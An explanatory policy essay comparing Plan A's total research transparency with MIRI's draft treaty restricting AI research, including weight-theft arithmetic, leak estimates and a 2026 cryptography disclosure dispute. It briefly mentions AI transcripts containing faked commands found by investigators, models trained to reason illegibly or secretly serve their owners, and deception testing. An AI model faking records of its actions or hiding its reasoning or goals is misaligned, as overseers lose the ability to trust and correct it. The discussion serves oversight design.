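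*Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work. The two countries would control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. They estimate that a project using the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason they don't want the slowdown to last much longer than that.

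Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models. Both countries would cap how capable the models could be and raise the cap at the same rate. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models reached about the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AI systems would then do most of the alignment research in guarded data centres, while people and AI systems from other companies and countries watched them.

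Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time. The second is total research transparency, under which developers would have to publish their frontier training methods, architectures and safety techniques.

### What Plan A would publish and what it would lock away

Under the plan, some data centres would only run approved models for customers. Others would be for research, and all training and experiments would take place there. The research centres would keep three stores of information:

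| Store | Contents | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Weights, internal activity, some training data and some training settings | No person directly, including the company's own staff |
| Internal | Code, prompts, the written reasoning of AI systems and most other records | People inside the secured site; outsiders could request any of it |
| Public | A log of everything that enters or leaves, including answers to requests | Everyone |

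Anyone could rent computing power inside a research centre. A university group could run experiments on checkpoints of a model still in training, watch the training results or have an AI system search the records. The group would have the same access as the company's researchers, though probably much less money to spend on experiments.

To protect the weights, the centre would let out only about one megabyte of data per second. Users would bid for this capacity, and whatever left the building would also go into the public log. A thief would have to hide the weights in that traffic:

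time to steal a model = size of the model / (data rate × share of traffic carrying stolen data)

A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up two terabytes. Stealing it would take 23 days if all the traffic carried stolen data, about six years if 1 percent did, and about 63 years if 0.1 percent did. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that such a theft would take decades. For a model of this size, inspectors would have to keep the share of traffic carrying stolen data below about 0.3 percent to make the theft take at least 20 years. The slow connection therefore gives little protection unless inspectors check the traffic well.

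Guards would also search people for storage devices. The transfer of finished models to the centres that serve customers may be a weaker point, because that connection has to be fast.

People could still use older models privately for everyday tasks, without leaving a record. AI systems doing dangerous work, such as research relevant to pandemics, would have to keep records, which guards would carry to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

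### How openness is meant to help safety research

The most direct benefit would be more researchers. Most people who could do alignment research are outside the frontier companies, and under Plan A any of them could experiment on the newest models. They could also criticise a company's safety case in public. Governments that want technical advice today often have to ask the companies they are trying to regulate, because few other experts have seen the latest evidence.

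Openness would also make cheating harder, because a company that can perhaps predict what a few overworked inspectors will look for cannot predict every analysis that thousands of strangers might run on its records.

The forecasters also expect openness to weaken the race between companies. For example, many researchers want AI systems to keep reasoning in words that people can read. A company might gain an advantage by training a model to reason in a form nobody can read, and it has a reason to try if it suspects that a rival is doing so. If every company published its methods, each could see that its rivals weren't trying this, and they could soon copy any method that gave it an advantage.

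A METR staff member who helped produce the *Frontier Risk Report* welcomed the idea in a reply to Plan A. For that report, METR had to show the companies in advance that each question was clearly connected to misalignment. It could not ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trains its models, which might have revealed problems nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a tiny group at METR could discuss them.

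The METR employee concluded that anything less than total research transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust AI systems that may soon have great power over them. The Hugging Face investigation supports this conclusion, since the investigators found the faked commands only after OpenAI gave them far more transcripts. The argument is also against METR's interest, because privileged access would be worth much less if everyone had it.

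The same employee said total research transparency would be very hard to achieve, because companies would lose enormously valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. METR therefore expects to work towards a more limited system of outside audits and embedded assessments.

Openness could also discourage some useful work. A company might avoid testing its model for deception if it could not keep an embarrassing result private. This matters less if outsiders can run the same test, but they would have to think of it and pay for it. A public fund for computing power would help, since otherwise the richest companies and governments would do most of the experiments.

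### A treaty that restricts research

MIRI's draft agreement would stop much of the research that Plan A would publish. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains its fifteen articles, which begin with a ban on developing superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and an international technical body would monitor AI chips and training. The limits depend on how many computing operations a training run uses in total:

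| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and the technical body monitors it |
| More than 10²³ spent on further training of an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The technical body could authorise some specialised runs, for example for narrow safety or medical purposes.

Many small safety experiments would need no approval. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, the amount that requires approval. Chen's AI agents used one chip for half an hour per attempt, which at that rate is about one 5,600th of that amount. Owners could also keep running their existing frontier models under monitoring, although the agreement seems to leave them free to refuse outside researchers.

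Small experiments could still break the rules on research. The draft restricts work that would bring AI materially closer to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This includes much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would either ban each restricted activity or classify it as controlled, which would let researchers continue under monitoring. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

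The draft does not exempt research because its purpose is safety. What matters is the likely effect, so the rules might apply to safety work roughly as follows:

| Work | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Testing an existing model for deception | Permitted |
| Studying an existing model's internal activity | Permitted |
| Trying a new safety method on a small model | Permitted, unless it would also make models much more capable |
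| Using a new safety method in a run above 10²² operations | Special approval |
| Making general-purpose training much cheaper, for any reason | Controlled or banned |

New methods are the hardest case. In monitored runs, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods and would treat an unfamiliar one as evidence of forbidden research. A researcher with a better way to train honest models would therefore need permission to try it on a larger model. Nora Belrose warned of this in 2023. Safety research can also improve capabilities. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as alignment research and later helped make chatbots popular products. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that inspectors would have trouble telling harmless AI work from dangerous work.

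To catch violations, the two governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so tracking many of them might be feasible. They also suggest paying capability researchers to work on safety, much as an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work in the 1990s.

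The results would reach far fewer people than under Plan A. The technical body could test new models but would keep the details secret unless its director thought releasing them was necessary to reduce the risk of extinction. Outside researchers would have trouble checking such tests or building on them.

MIRI and the AI Futures Project also disagree about who can solve alignment. Plan A relies on AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems of this kind could solve the problem quickly, or that people could be confident of controlling them. They would stop before anyone built AI able to automate AI research, leaving much more of the work to people. If they are right about the AI systems, Plan A's extra researchers would be studying something too dangerous to have built. However, a treaty could delay safety research by decades if they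 are wrong.

### More people to find flaws, or cheaper dangerous models

Open research lets more people notice a mistake, but it can also teach them to build a dangerous model cheaply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If this continued, the time for the cost to fall a hundredfold would be:

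log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

A model that needs 10²⁴ operations to train today, the treaty's limit, would then need only 10²². Sixteen chips could train it in about a week, and the treaty's inspectors would have no reason to look. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have delivered about two years' worth of savings at once.

Secrecy does not fully prevent this, because people remember what they learn. The forecasters behind Plan A made rough guesses of how much new knowledge about algorithms would leak under three arrangements, and they admit they are not security experts:

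| Arrangement | Who can see the research | Share of new methods that leaks to secret projects |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside guarded sites; others get redacted reports | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only people inside, who may not leave or send messages out | 14% |

Filtered transparency resembles a compulsory form of embedded evaluation. By these guesses, publishing everything would add only 20 percentage points to the leaks. But the amount that leaks also depends on how much there is to leak:

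leaked progress = share that leaks × progress made

Total research transparency might slow algorithmic progress, because companies could no longer profit from secret methods. If it reduced progress by 30 percent, no more would leak than under filtered transparency. It would have to reduce progress by 79 percent for leaks to be as small as under algorithmic security. Plan A also has the two governments deliberately slow algorithmic progress, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

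A critic of the plan thinks the forecasters overstate how much publication would discourage research, because a company can still profit from using a method first. The critic also worries that people could use new techniques to improve models whose weights are already public. Another critic objects that nobody can take back a published method if the policy turns out to be a mistake. This is a strong argument for a government to start with less openness and increase it later.

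The forecasters accept the leaks because they fear poor regulation more than secret projects. Their judgement depends heavily on how well the chip inspections work. If inspectors found 98.5 percent of chips, a secret project with the best published methods would still have little computing power, but if they missed a tenth, publishing those methods would be much more dangerous.

Governments could set different rules for different kinds of research. Incident records and most test results could be public under either plan. The case for restriction is strongest for methods that make training much cheaper. Safety techniques that also improve capabilities would still need case-by-case decisions, which outside researchers should be able to appeal.

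### The cryptography findings of 2026

A dispute in late 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, raised the same questions. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found flaws in the mathematics behind some internet encryption. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

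The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026) says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei writes that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the findings, and that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. The NSA has since pushed back on the reports, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

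Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They consulted the government closely on what to disclose. They also argued against slowing legitimate research, citing Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award.

Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, because defenders need time to respond. But she distinguishes this from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system after many independent experts have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial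 interest in the field.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her doubt about containment. Her article also shows a drawback of secrecy. Anthropic had published other results, on a newer kind of cryptography, so she could judge for herself that the attack was far from practical. For the secret findings, she had to rely on the authorities' assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

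But organisations can switch to newer cryptographic standards that do not share these weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Once enough others have switched, publishing the methods will do much less harm. There might be no similar remedy for a cheap way to train a dangerous model, in which case delaying publication would only postpone the problem.

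The case also shows a gap in Plan A. Companies would test their unreleased models in the research centres, where outsiders could request the reasoning of AI systems. Without an exception, someone could have obtained the details of these weaknesses before anyone had fixed them. The plan lets developers withhold a small amount of sensitive information, but it would need a clear rule for discoveries like this one, with a publication date and someone outside the company to check that the secrecy was still justified.

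### Concentration of power

Even if a small group could do all the safety research well, another reason to involve more people would be that whoever controls the most capable AI may gain great economic and military power. Scher and colleagues think that, on the present course, between one and ten people might control superintelligence.

A company or government could also train a model to secretly serve its own interests. Under total research transparency, outsiders could look for this in the training records, and hiding it would require both the American and Chinese monitors to miss it or help conceal it. Publication would also help companies in other countries catch up, giving users a choice of several AI systems. This openness matters especially in Plan A because, around 2040, governments would give AI systems they considered aligned the final say over things like nuclear weapons. People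 would have much better reason to accept that if they had been able to examine the systems for years.

Knowing how a model works does not give someone control over it, however. Under Plan A, the weights would stay in guarded data centres, and the companies and governments running those centres could deny everyone else access in a crisis. Open-weight models would give users more independence. CFG, a European think tank, says they help prevent concentration of power but require strong defences against misuse.

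Both Plan A and MIRI's treaty would also give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power. In Plan A, other countries would be observers with little voting power. In MIRI's draft, the two governments would initially make up the whole executive council and could veto the technical body's decisions. A government could use the monitoring of data centres and researchers to suppress critics. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course more dangerous. They suggest limiting the inspectors' powers, having several countries share control, and making the process more transparent. Their draft also protects whistleblowers.

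A joint laboratory would put even more power in one place, and its security rules might keep the public from seeing how its members used that power. Governments could reduce this danger by publishing the laboratory's safety findings and letting independent teams work there. Letting a single company use its lead to work on safety creates a similar problem with fewer checks, because its executives would decide both what to study and when to resume development.

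Plan A gives the public the largest part in the research, but running experiments would not in itself give people a vote on how fast to raise the cap on capabilities or which safety research deserved an exception. Under any of the international plans, Landemore's citizens' assembly could help decide how fast to raise the cap. It would be better informed under Plan A, because its members could hear from independent researchers who had examined the newest models.
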